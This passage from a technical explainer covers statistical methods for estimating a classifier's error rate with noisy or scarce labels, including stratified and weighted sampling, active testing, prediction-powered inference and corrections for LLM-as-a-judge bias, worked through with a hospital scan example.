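The guidance requires confidence intervals but neither requires nor suggests correcting for errors in the reference. For rapid COVID-19 tests, the FDA required a PCR reference and granted emergency authorisation to tests with an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. The antigen test's 84.6% agreement with positive PCR results meets that threshold, but the bounds on its true sensitivity only just reach it.

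### Re-checking only the disagreements

When labels may be wrong, one way to save effort is to re-check only the inputs on which the model and the label disagree, which medical researchers call discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues report that critics object to this method because the result of the test under evaluation helps determine the reference it is judged against, and that the FDA also considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

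With two classes and a perfect second check, the bias is easy to calculate. The check removes every false error but misses inputs where the model and the label are both wrong. The result is p − s, which is never higher than the true pmi. If the hospital's mistakes are independent, the corrected count is 990 errors, much closer to the true 1,000 than the uncorrected 1,980. If 500 mistakes are shared, the corrected count is 500, while the uncorrected count happens to be correct.

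In this simple case, re-checking brings the estimate closer to the truth only if fewer than a third of the wrong labels coincide with model errors, a proportion the tester rarely knows. This result fits the conclusion of Subtil and colleagues that the method is usually biased in the test's favour but is the best choice in some situations.

The audit in *Jais 3* has the same weakness because it reviewed only questions that at least one of several strong models had answered incorrectly. Using several models makes the selection less dependent on any one of them, but a mislabeled question stays in the benchmark if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

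The tester can fix this by also re-checking a random sample of the agreements. If all 1,000 agreements in the sample are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all agreements are wrong. At a hospital with a pmi of 1%, there could still be almost 300 undetected errors.

### Scoring against a spread of expert opinion

Sometimes a second check leaves the correct label uncertain because competent experts disagree. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that even examining tissue under a microscope, the standard method for diagnosing skin disease, produces only moderate agreement among experts. Test designers usually take a majority vote, which treats a two-to-one decision like a unanimous one. The paper recommends recording the spread of opinions as a probability and using measures that accept such labels, including a version of the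 AUC.

A simple measure of this kind scores each answer by the share of experts who agree with it. Suppose three radiologists label 100 scans, agreeing on 80 and splitting two to one on 20. Model A sides with the minority on the 20 disputed scans and agrees with all three radiologists on the rest. Model B sides with the majority on the disputed scans but contradicts all three radiologists on 20 of the others. Scored against the majority label, both models get 80%. With partial credit, model A scores 80 + 20 × 1/3, or 86.7%, and model B scores 60 + 20 × 2/3, or 73.3%.

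The partial-credit score is the chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen radiologist about a randomly chosen scan, so it does not give the pmi. Even a model that always agreed with the majority would score only 93.3%, whether or not the majority was right. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about bone marrow samples, on which specialists often disagree. A model that matches 94% of the specialists' labels is not necessarily right about 94% of patients.

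Partial credit also treats all experts as equally reliable. *STABLEVAL* (2026) instead estimates how often each judge confuses one class with another and how ambiguous each item is. However, if the judges all make the same mistake, comparing their labels will not reveal it. The same problem arises when testers compare several models with one another.

Some fields may have no single correct answer to estimate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of chatbot answers to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. A tester in such a field has to choose a standard for the error rate to be meaningful.

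### Labelling to a chosen accuracy

Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2025), in *Effort-Optimized, Accuracy-Driven Labelling and Validation of Test Inputs for DL Systems*, start from the label accuracy that a test needs and try to reach it with as little manual work as possible. Their method, OPAL, works as follows:

1. People label a varied sample of the inputs, which OPAL divides into two parts.
2. OPAL trains several existing image classifiers further on the first part.
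3. On the second part, an optimisation program looks for the rule that leaves the fewest inputs to people while keeping the labels at the chosen accuracy. The rule accepts an automatic label only if all the classifiers agree and a weighted sum of their confidence scores is high enough.
4. OPAL applies this rule to the remaining inputs, and people label those that fail it.

With a target accuracy of 100%, OPAL's labels on nine image datasets were 98.8% accurate on average, and people had to label 44.2% of the images. No competing labelling method exceeded 94.5% with the same amount of manual work. OPAL missed its target because it enforces that target only on the second part of the hand-labelled sample. If the rule makes no mistakes on 300 images, it could still be wrong on 1% of the others, or more, because OPAL chose the rule to fit those 300.

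Amini and colleagues count every human label as correct, so all the mistakes are in the automatic labels, about 2% of which are wrong. The wrong labels are on images to which several classifiers confidently gave the same wrong answer. A similar model under test may well give that answer too, and its errors would then be hidden because they match the labels.

At the same percentages, the hospital would have to label 44,200 scans by hand and would still have 1,200 wrong labels, more than the model's 1,000 errors. The tester could then say only that the pmi is within 1.2 percentage points of the measured rate. Verifying a random sample of 1,000 scans and finding ten errors would give a narrower 95% interval, from 0.48% to 1.83%, with far less work.

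## Choosing which inputs to label

The hospital's tester can't get more than 1,000 labels, but can choose more carefully which scans to label. The model's outputs on all 100,000 scans are already available and hint at which scans it misclassified. Several methods use these hints to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. They all assume the labels are correct.

The baseline is simple random sampling, which gives every scan the same chance of selection. Its precision is measured by the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples. For an error rate p and n labels, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At the hospital this is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or 0.315 percentage points. The formula doesn't involve the confidence scores, so bad scores can't make the estimate less precise.

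### Dividing the inputs into strata

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. Suppose the tester sorts the scans by the model's confidence score:

| Stratum | Scans | Errors | Error rate | Best number of labels | Errors expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 90,000 | 180 | 0.2% | 594 | 1.2 |
| Low confidence | 10,000 | 820 | 8.2% | 406 | 33.3 |

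The sample contains about 34 errors, so its raw error rate is about 3.4%. To get an unbiased estimate for all scans, the tester weights each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of all scans: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%.

The law of total variance explains why this helps. If each scan counts as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, then

total variance = average variance within the strata + variance between the strata's error rates

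At the hospital, this is 0.0099 = 0.009324 + 0.000576. A random sample can contain too many low-confidence scans by chance, which makes the estimate too high. Stratified sampling removes the second term by fixing the number of scans from each stratum. If the labels are split in proportion to stratum size, with 900 for the large stratum and 100 for the small one, the first term is unchanged. The second term was only 6% of the total, so the standard error falls from 0.315 to 0.305 points.

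The tester gains much more by moving labels to the stratum where results vary most. The best split, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √(e(1 − e)) for an error rate e. The products are 0.9 × 0.0447 = 0.0402 and 0.1 × 0.2744 = 0.0274, which gives the 594 and 406 labels in the table. The standard error is then (0.0402 + 0.0274)/√1,000, or 0.214 percentage points. Simple random sampling would need about 2,160 labels to reach the same standard error.

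The tester can also form strata from the model's predictions instead of its confidence. The model flagged 1,800 scans, half of them wrongly, and misclassified only about 0.1% of the rest. The best split is then 223 flagged and 777 unflagged scans, which lowers the standard error to 0.128 points. But the 777 unflagged scans would contain only about one missed case, so the tester would still know little about the model's sensitivity.

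In practice, the tester doesn't know the error rates in advance and has to guess or estimate them from a first round of labels, which can be misleading. If the tester labels 50 high-confidence scans, there is a 90% chance of finding no errors. In that case, a rule that estimates the variance from these labels would put it at zero and might assign no more labels to the stratum, even though it contains 180 errors.

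The same problem affects the confidence bound. Even a sample of 594 high-confidence scans has a 30% chance of containing no errors, and the usual formula would then put that stratum's error rate at exactly zero. The failure-free rule shows only that the rate is below about 0.5%, so the stratum could still contribute up to 0.45 percentage points to the pmi.

### When the model is confident and wrong

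Li and colleagues tested confidence strata on networks that read handwritten digits. They put the 80% of images with the highest confidence in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the lowest 10% in a third, and gave these strata 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. On three normally trained networks, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. Since the variance under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the method needed 62% to 80% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same variance.

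They then trained three more networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as eights and zeros. A network trained this way learns to classify an eight as a zero, and nothing in its training lowers its confidence in that answer. The accuracy of these networks fell to 77–80%, and the variance of the stratified estimate rose to 2.9–3.8 times that of random sampling.

Most of this loss comes from the allocation. If errors were equally common in all three strata, the variance would be 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling, because 80% of the images get only 20% of the labels. Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size would have avoided this, but the gain would be smaller when the scores are good. The estimate remained unbiased in both cases, but a tester with one sample would have had a much less precise estimate than expected.

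### Matching the sample to the dataset

Li and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when confidence scores are unreliable. They adapted an idea from ordinary software testing, in which testers try to run every branch of a program. Inputs that follow the same branch tend to succeed or fail together, so testing many of them wastes effort. A neural network has no such branches, but the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes its final answer, also show which inputs it processes similarly.

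Their method, cross-entropy sampling, looks for a small sample in which these numbers have nearly the same distribution as in the whole operational dataset:

1. Divide the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections.
2. Pick 30 inputs at random to start the sample.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's distribution closest to that of the whole dataset. Cross-entropy is the measure of closeness.
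4. Repeat the third step until the budget runs out, then label the sample and report the share of correct answers.

In 20 experiments with samples of up to 180 labels, the average variance was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling. The method therefore needed about half as many labels, and it kept this advantage on the networks with swapped training labels. The smallest saving, about 30%, was on a network with 98.7% accuracy, the closest to the hospital's model. On ImageNet, 180 labels gave a standard error of a little over 2 points, while random sampling would have given a little over 3.

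Li and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the dataset on all neurons jointly. The algorithm matches each neuron separately, on the assumption that the neurons are roughly independent. It also doesn't give each input a known probability of selection, so the tester has no weights to correct a mismatch. Whether the sample is representative depends on whether errors follow the patterns in the hidden layer.

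### Giving risky inputs a higher chance

A tester can also give each input its own chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the probability that a draw picks input i, for example in proportion to one minus its confidence score. The tester makes n draws from the N inputs, possibly picking the same input twice, and computes

estimated pmi = (1/n) Σ errorᵢ / (N πᵢ)

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, published in 1943. It works like inverse-probability weighting for missing labels, except that the tester sets the probabilities and so knows them. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input the classifier might get wrong has some chance of being selected.

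Suppose the hospital model's scores are perfectly calibrated in each stratum, at 0.998 for the high-confidence scans and 0.918 for the others. About 180 of 1,000 draws would then be high-confidence scans and 820 would be low-confidence. The sample would contain about 68 errors, compared with 10 in a random sample, but the standard error would still be 0.315 points. The same is true whenever every input has some chance of being misclassified and is drawn with probability proportional to that chance. This method finds more errors, but it labels too few of the inputs least likely to be misclassified to improve the estimate.

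The estimate is more precise if the tester draws each input with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being misclassified. This gives almost the same split as the best strata and a standard error of 0.216 points.

Overconfident scores make the estimate less precise because they give rare errors large weights. With calibrated scores, each low-confidence error that the tester finds adds about 0.012 points to the estimated pmi, and each high-confidence error adds 0.5 points. Now suppose the model gives the high-confidence scans a score of 0.9998, although it misclassifies 0.2% of them. The tester would then rarely draw such a scan. In 96% of samples, no high-confidence error would appear, and the estimate would be about 0.8%. Most of the other samples would contain one, which would add 4.2 points and raise the estimate to about 5%. The average over all samples would still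 be 1%, but the standard error would be 0.87 points, so 1,000 labels would give only as much precision as about 130 random ones.

A simple protection is to choose each scan uniformly at random from all scans half of the time, and use the scores the other half. No error can then have more than twice the weight it would have in a random sample, so the variance is at most about double that of random sampling. In the overconfident example, this reduces the standard error from 0.87 to 0.22 points.

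### Adaptive selection

DeepEST, a method from 2021, also selects some inputs at random and others according to their scores. In *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, Guerriero (2022) says DeepEST aims to find as many misclassifications as possible while still giving an unbiased estimate of accuracy. He proposes combining it with automatic checkers that monitor the model between rounds of labelling.

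DeepEST uses a survey technique for rare populations. It picks the first input at random. At each later step, it either picks another at random or favours inputs with links to those already in the sample. A link exists only if an input's risk score passes a threshold. The selection probabilities therefore change from step to step, but the tester can compute them. If an input is selected with probability q, that step's estimate of the total number of errors is the number already found, plus 1/q if the new input is an error. DeepEST averages these estimates over all the steps.

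Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth proposed in 2021, uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct labels. It favours inputs on which the tested model has a high expected loss, as estimated with the surrogate. For a plain error count, the expected loss is the chance of an error, so the square-root rule applies here too. The tester can retrain the surrogate as labels arrive. A surrogate may help find confident mistakes that can't be detected from the tested model's own scores, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes.

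To remove the bias, active testing weights the result for the m-th labelled input, out of M labels and N inputs, by

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the chance that this input had at its step. If the selection is random, every weight is 1. The weights also all become 1 if the tester labels the whole dataset, so the estimate is then exact. In experiments on image datasets, Kossen and his co-authors got more precise estimates than with random sampling for the same number of labels.

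Repeatedly retraining a surrogate takes too much compute for large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that a surrogate can be smaller than the tested model, learn the task from a few examples in its prompt, and stay unchanged throughout the test.

### The DeepSample comparison

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They used budgets of 50 to 800 labels and repeated each test 30 times, for 33,000 runs in total. With 200 labels, and confidence as the risk score where a method needed one, they found this many errors on average in digits (MNIST) and in two sets of small photographs:

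| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probabilities (Hansen-Hurwitz) | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The accuracy estimates differed less. Most methods performed about equally well, but DeepEST and a two-stage method were clearly worse. Guerriero and colleagues ranked the methods by precision in 24 ways. Stratified sampling was in the top three in 22 of these rankings and simple random sampling in 12. Cross-entropy sampling was in the top three in four, all for the steering-angle networks, and DeepEST in none. The rankings reuse the same runs, and many neighbouring methods differ only slightly.

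The two-stage method picks a stratum with probability proportional to its total risk score, then picks an input at random within it. Its estimates jumped whenever the sample included a mistake with a misleading score, such as one made with high confidence. In three cases, its typical estimation error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of these rare, heavily weighted mistakes.

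Sampling with unequal probabilities gave the best compromise between precision and finding errors. On MNIST it found almost five times as many errors as random sampling without a clear loss of precision, as expected from the arithmetic for calibrated scores. But the models in the study had error rates of about 5% to 43%, so the results are weaker evidence about classifiers with error rates of 1% or less.

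### A replication on language models for code

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether such findings hold for language models that classify program code. They tested 17 fine-tuned models on recognising clones (code fragments that do the same thing), finding security vulnerabilities, and finding "technical debt" (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). They combined 12 selection methods with seven risk scores, added simple random sampling as a baseline, and repeated everything 30 times.

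With 200 labels, the typical error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, was as follows. The ranges cover the seven risk scores.

| Method | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| K-centre strata | 1.9–2.3 | 2.8–3.3 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Unequal probabilities (Hansen-Hurwitz) | 2.2–2.7 | 3.1–3.9 | 3.0–3.5 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 8.4–9.6 | 4.9–8.8 |
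| Rao-Hartley-Cochran | 8.5–11.3 | 12.5–16.7 | 6.1–13.2 |

K-centre strata and a similar method were the most reliable choices. With K-centre strata, the tester spreads centres as far apart as possible along the range of risk scores, assigns each input to the nearest centre and samples at random within each group. The gain for vulnerabilities was small, since an error of 3.2 points instead of 3.4 saves only about 11% of the labels.

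One of the clone detectors is 99% accurate, so it has the same error rate as the hospital's model. Asgari and colleagues report a typical error of 0.5 points when they estimated its accuracy using K-centre strata based on confidence. By the standard formula, 200 random labels would give a typical error of 0.7 points, and it would take about 400 to reach 0.5. This gain is close to that of the best confidence strata in the hospital example.

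The Rao-Hartley-Cochran method divides the inputs into as many random groups as there are labels and draws one input from each group by risk score, so it never picks the same input twice. In theory, this makes it slightly more precise than the Hansen-Hurwitz method with the same scores, and Guerriero and colleagues found the two almost equal. In the replication, however, its error was up to five times as large. With confidence as the score, it also found 83 errors among the clones, compared with 44 for the Hansen-Hurwitz method, so the two methods can't have used the scores in the same way. The difference is hard to explain, but it probably comes from the implementation.

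DeepEST and Rao-Hartley-Cochran were again the strongest overall for finding errors. The most useful scores for this were confidence and the gap between the two most likely classes. Scores that measure how unusual an input looks inside the network, compared with the training data, worked better for estimating accuracy. They take more computing, but the median time for all the scores together was about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs, which is short compared with expert labeling.

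### Selection under distribution shift

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods in 30 settings, many of which mixed ordinary inputs with corrupted, adversarial or otherwise shifted ones. In the 22 classification settings, with 50 to 200 labels, random sampling had the smallest average error, 1.97 points. Two methods that choose a varied set of inputs came close, at 2.16 and 2.19 points. Cross-entropy sampling was off by about 3.3 points, and DeepEST by 22.68. The ranking changed little across kinds of shift.

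The figure for DeepEST is not a fair measure of the method, because Zhang and colleagues computed every estimate as the plain accuracy on the selected inputs, without the weights that DeepEST needs. On a digit-reading network with a true error rate of 5.1%, DeepEST selected 38 errors among an average of 125 labels, a raw error rate of about 30%. That is about 25 points above the true rate, almost exactly the error they report for DeepEST on that network. The comparisons by Guerriero and Asgari are therefore better evidence about DeepEST.

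In one setting, with film reviews and 500 to 1,000 labels, the two methods that choose varied inputs gave estimates that were off by 0.44 and 0.68 points, compared with 1.29 for random sampling. But these methods do not select inputs with known probabilities. If a sample over-represents unusual inputs and the model errs more often on those, the tester has no weights to correct the estimate.

### Deciding when to stop

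All these studies fix the number of labels in advance. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a rule for when to stop labelling. If a label costs c and finding an error is worth v, the next label is worth buying only if its chance of revealing an error is greater than c/v. For example, if a label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the tester should stop when that chance falls below 5%.

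AdaStop labels the inputs on which the model is least certain first, so errors become rarer as the test goes on. It estimates the current chance of an error from the last 20 labels. On a network that misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 photographs, it stopped after 2,348 labels, having found 945 of the errors (79%). Across six combinations of dataset and network, it found 65% to 84% of the errors with 9% to 30% of the labels.

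With a window of 20 labels, every threshold from 1% to 5% gave the same stopping point. One error in 20 labels is already 5%, so all these thresholds require 20 labels in a row without an error. Shen and colleagues instead attribute the shared stopping point to sharp drops in the error rate. Even if the classifier were still wrong on one input in ten, a given run of 20 labels would contain no errors 12% of the time. Waiting for 50 correct answers in a row found 90% of the errors with 33% of the labels, and its net value was 10% higher at the same prices.

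The rule is meant for finding errors and does not estimate reliability. The error rate among the 2,348 labelled photographs is 40%, compared with 12% in the whole set. The tester can still use these labels by treating the labelled photographs as a fully labelled stratum with exactly 945 errors and randomly sampling the other 7,652. With 500 more labels, the standard error of the overall error rate would be about 0.6 points. A random sample of 500 from the whole set, without the earlier labels, would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

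## Correcting many machine labels with a few trusted ones

The hospital's tester can also use an automatic checker that examines every model output and rejects those that look wrong. The checker might be a larger model that is too slow for daily use. Software testers call this kind of automatic, fallible substitute for a human oracle a pseudo-oracle. Its verdicts cost little, but its mistakes bias an error rate computed from those verdicts alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2023, removes this bias with a small random sample of trusted labels.

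### How the correction works

Suppose the checker catches 70% of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 0.2% of its correct outputs. On the 100,000 scans, this gives:

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Model right | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |
| Total | 898 | 99,102 | 100,000 |

The tester sees only the bottom row, which suggests a pmi of 0.9%. To find out how far off this is, the tester gets trusted labels for 1,000 randomly chosen scans. On average, such a sample contains three errors that the checker missed and two correct outputs that it rejected, so the checker's count is too low by about one per 1,000 scans. Adding this 0.1% to the checker's 0.9% gives the correct pmi of 1%.

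Let e be 1 if the model is wrong about a scan and 0 if it is right, and let c be 1 if the checker rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. With n labelled and N unlabelled scans,

estimated pmi = (average of c over the N unlabelled scans) + (average of e − c over the n labelled scans)

The estimate is unbiased however bad the checker is, because the second term corrects the checker's average mistake. This requires correct labels for a random sample, and the checker must not have been trained on those labels.

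Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate:

variance = Var(c)/N + Var(e − c)/n

The first term is tiny when there are many unlabelled scans. The second term depends on how often the checker is wrong, since e − c is zero whenever the checker is right. At the hospital, the standard error falls from 0.315 percentage points with the 1,000 labels alone to 0.225. The estimate now varies with the roughly five checker mistakes in the sample instead of the ten model errors, which halves the variance.

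### Relying less on a poor checker

If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs instead of 0.2%, it still judges about 98.7% of the scans correctly. But the standard error rises to 0.361 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the checker. A program that accepted every output would be right on 99% of the scans and add no information. When errors are rare, the correction helps only if the checker makes fewer mistakes than the model, and this checker makes 1,290 compared with the model's 1,000.

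A weighted version, known as PPI++, avoids this problem by applying only part of the correction:

estimated pmi = (average of e over the labelled scans) + w × (average of c over the unlabelled scans − average of c over the labelled scans)

With w = 0, the tester ignores the checker, and with w = 1, the formula is the same as the unweighted one. If the labelled scans happen to contain more rejected outputs than usual, they probably also contain more errors than usual, and the second term lowers the estimate to allow for this. The best weight is

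w = Cov(e, c) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(c)]

where Cov(e, c) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the checker's rejections go together with real errors. For the two checkers, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Unweighted | Best weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.225 | 0.77 | 0.214 |
| 1% | 0.361 | 0.41 | 0.267 |

With the best weight, the standard error is never higher than without the checker. If unlabelled scans are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²) times what it would be with the trusted labels alone, where r is the correlation between e and c. When errors are rare, r² is roughly the share of errors that the checker catches multiplied by the share of its rejections that are right. For the better checker this is 0.70 × 0.78, or about 0.55, so using its verdicts is equivalent to having slightly more than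 twice as many trusted labels.

### Language models as judges

The most common checkers of this kind are now language models that grade other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that researchers turned to them because many questions to chatbots are open-ended and have no reference answer, which makes it very hard to program fixed rules for scoring the replies. A language model can instead choose the better of two answers or score a single answer.

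Dorner and colleagues review evidence that these judges favour their own outputs and longer answers. Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order if its labels are not corrected. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right and six more, while model B gets the same 84 right and ten more. B is the better model, but it scores 90 against the judge's answers while A scores 94, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when there are two classes and every model is right wherever the judge is. In a more realistic test, they ranked ten leading models of 2024 on the exam benchmark MMLU using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting order was very different from the true one.

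### The limit on label savings

A correction removes this bias, but it may not save many labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that trusted labels can be worth at most twice as much with a judge as without one, under these conditions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each of the judge's verdicts.
- The tester picks the answers for trusted labelling at random.
- The estimate is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, without modelling how its accuracy depends on the question.
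- The judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

The limit holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives. The proof first shows that no unbiased estimate of this kind has lower variance than the weighted one, and then that r² cannot exceed one half.

For rare errors, the second step follows from counting. The judge either catches or misses each of the model's errors, and its own mistakes are the errors it misses plus the correct answers it rejects. The missed errors count toward both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must reject at least as many correct answers as it catches errors. At least half of the judge's rejections are therefore wrong, so r² is at most about one half.

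A more accurate judge can save more labels. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference can make each trusted label worth at most 2/ε labels. For each to be worth ten, the judge can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. At the hospital, it would have to label about 99.8% of the scans correctly.

Savings in practice were smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for several judges on MMLU, and for GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts improved the results, but the factor still stayed below two for the strongest models. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges,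 not on how capable either one is.

The limit matters most for the newest models, which are often better than any available judge. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be right more often than the model.

Another way around the limit is to give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines the confidence scores of several classifiers. The method assumes that each class has a characteristic distribution of scores. It fits these distributions to the scores of all the inputs, then uses them to calculate the probability of each class for every unlabelled input.

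With 20 to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the method reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled examples alone. Random sampling would need about 26 times as many labels to reduce the error by the same factor. But the result depends on the fitted distributions, and if the classifiers are confidently wrong about the same inputs, the method can assign those inputs to the wrong class.

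### Reusing a judge's error rates

Another correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

corrected accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

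A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepts 60% of a model's answers if the model's true accuracy is 50%, and 84% if its true accuracy is 90%. The raw score is thus too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, and the formula corrects both errors.

The Rogan-Gladen formula allows the trusted labels to come from a set with a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets. On a set where 50% of the answers are correct, the judge's acceptance rate is 10 points too high. If the trusted labels came from that set, unweighted prediction-powered inference would subtract these 10 points from the stronger model's 84% and report 74%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give the correct 90%.

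But this formula wastes information when the tester can label a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose the same judge accepts 70% of a very large set of answers, which the formula corrects to an accuracy of 66.7%. With 200 trusted labels from that set, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points. Averaging the 200 labels alone would reduce the error to 3.3 points, and weighted prediction-powered inference would reduce it to 2.6.

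Lee and colleagues advise reporting the corrected accuracy with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the test answers and the judge's error rates. They also suggest labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

The formula can fail when testers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance. A judge only slightly better than chance therefore has a small J, and dividing by it magnifies any mismatch between the reused error rates and the judge's actual rates on the new model.

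For example, suppose two models are both 80% accurate, and a judge accepts 80% of each model's correct answers. It rejects 50% of the first model's wrong answers but only 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second model's wrong answers are more persuasive. The judge therefore gives them raw scores of 74% and 76%. If the tester corrects both scores with the first model's error rates, the results are 80% and 86.7%, so the correction widens a false difference of 2 points to almost 7.

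Fiedler found differences of this kind with two judges and two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had nearly the same J for both models on mathematics questions (0.64 and 0.67), but on biology questions its J was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. In one biology test, a comparison that applied judge error rates measured on one model to the other favoured the less accurate model, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

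Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model, reporting it with a confidence interval, and treating all results with caution when J is low. Testers should share error rates only if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, though this does not prove that sharing is safe. These checks use some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

Error rates borrowed from other image sets also gave unreliable results in an audit of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate how many of the benchmark's labels were wrong. For the half of the benchmark that does not come from ImageNet, the estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which other image set the judges' error rates came from. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%.

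*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy with constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the best-fitting values within set limits. The method includes the judge's error rates in this calculation, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and AUC

The original method handles averages such as the pmi, but a hospital also wants to know the model's sensitivity. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the weighted correction to the true-positive rate (another name for sensitivity), the false-positive rate and the AUC. The tester calculates the measure in three ways:

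1. On the labelled sample, using the trusted labels.
2. On the same sample, using predicted labels.
3. On the whole dataset, using predicted labels.

The estimate is the first result plus a weight times the third result minus the second. If some inputs were more likely to be labeled than others, and these probabilities are known, inverse-probability weights in the first two steps correct for this.

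In simulations with 1,000 labels, Zou and colleagues tried five sources of predicted labels, from the best possible predictor to random numbers. The correction never increased the standard error, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Even random numbers slightly improved the estimates of the true-positive and false-positive rates, though not of the AUC. The estimates of the two rates improved because the unlabelled data also show how many inputs test positive overall.

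They also trained a predictor on 2,000 Portuguese wines and evaluated the method on another 4,497, using density to test whether a wine was red or white. Each wine in the evaluation had a 20% or 30% chance of being labeled, depending on its quality rating. The correction reduced the standard error of the true-positive rate from 2.6 to 1.2 percentage points and that of the false-positive rate from 1.1 to 0.5. The standard error of the AUC fell from 0.015 to 0.008, close to the 0.007 that labeling every wine would have given. The reductions were this large because the predictor had an AUC of 0.996, far better than density alone at about 0.77.

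The gain for sensitivity would be much smaller at the hospital. A random sample of 1,000 scans contains about ten diseased ones, so the standard error of the model's sensitivity is about 9.5 points. If the better checker catches 70% of both missed cases and false alarms, the correction reduces the standard error only to about 8.3 points. The checker finds 70 of the 100 missed cases, but it also wrongly rejects 196 of the 98,100 correct "healthy" results, so most of the scans it flags as missed cases are healthy.

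A classifier's own scores can sometimes serve as the predicted labels. Zou and colleagues show that this can improve estimates of the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the AUC, but not of the mean squared error. The mean squared error compares the scores with the predicted labels, which are identical here, so the correction is zero. An error count has the same problem if the model's predicted classes serve as the labels.

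### Monitoring a model in use

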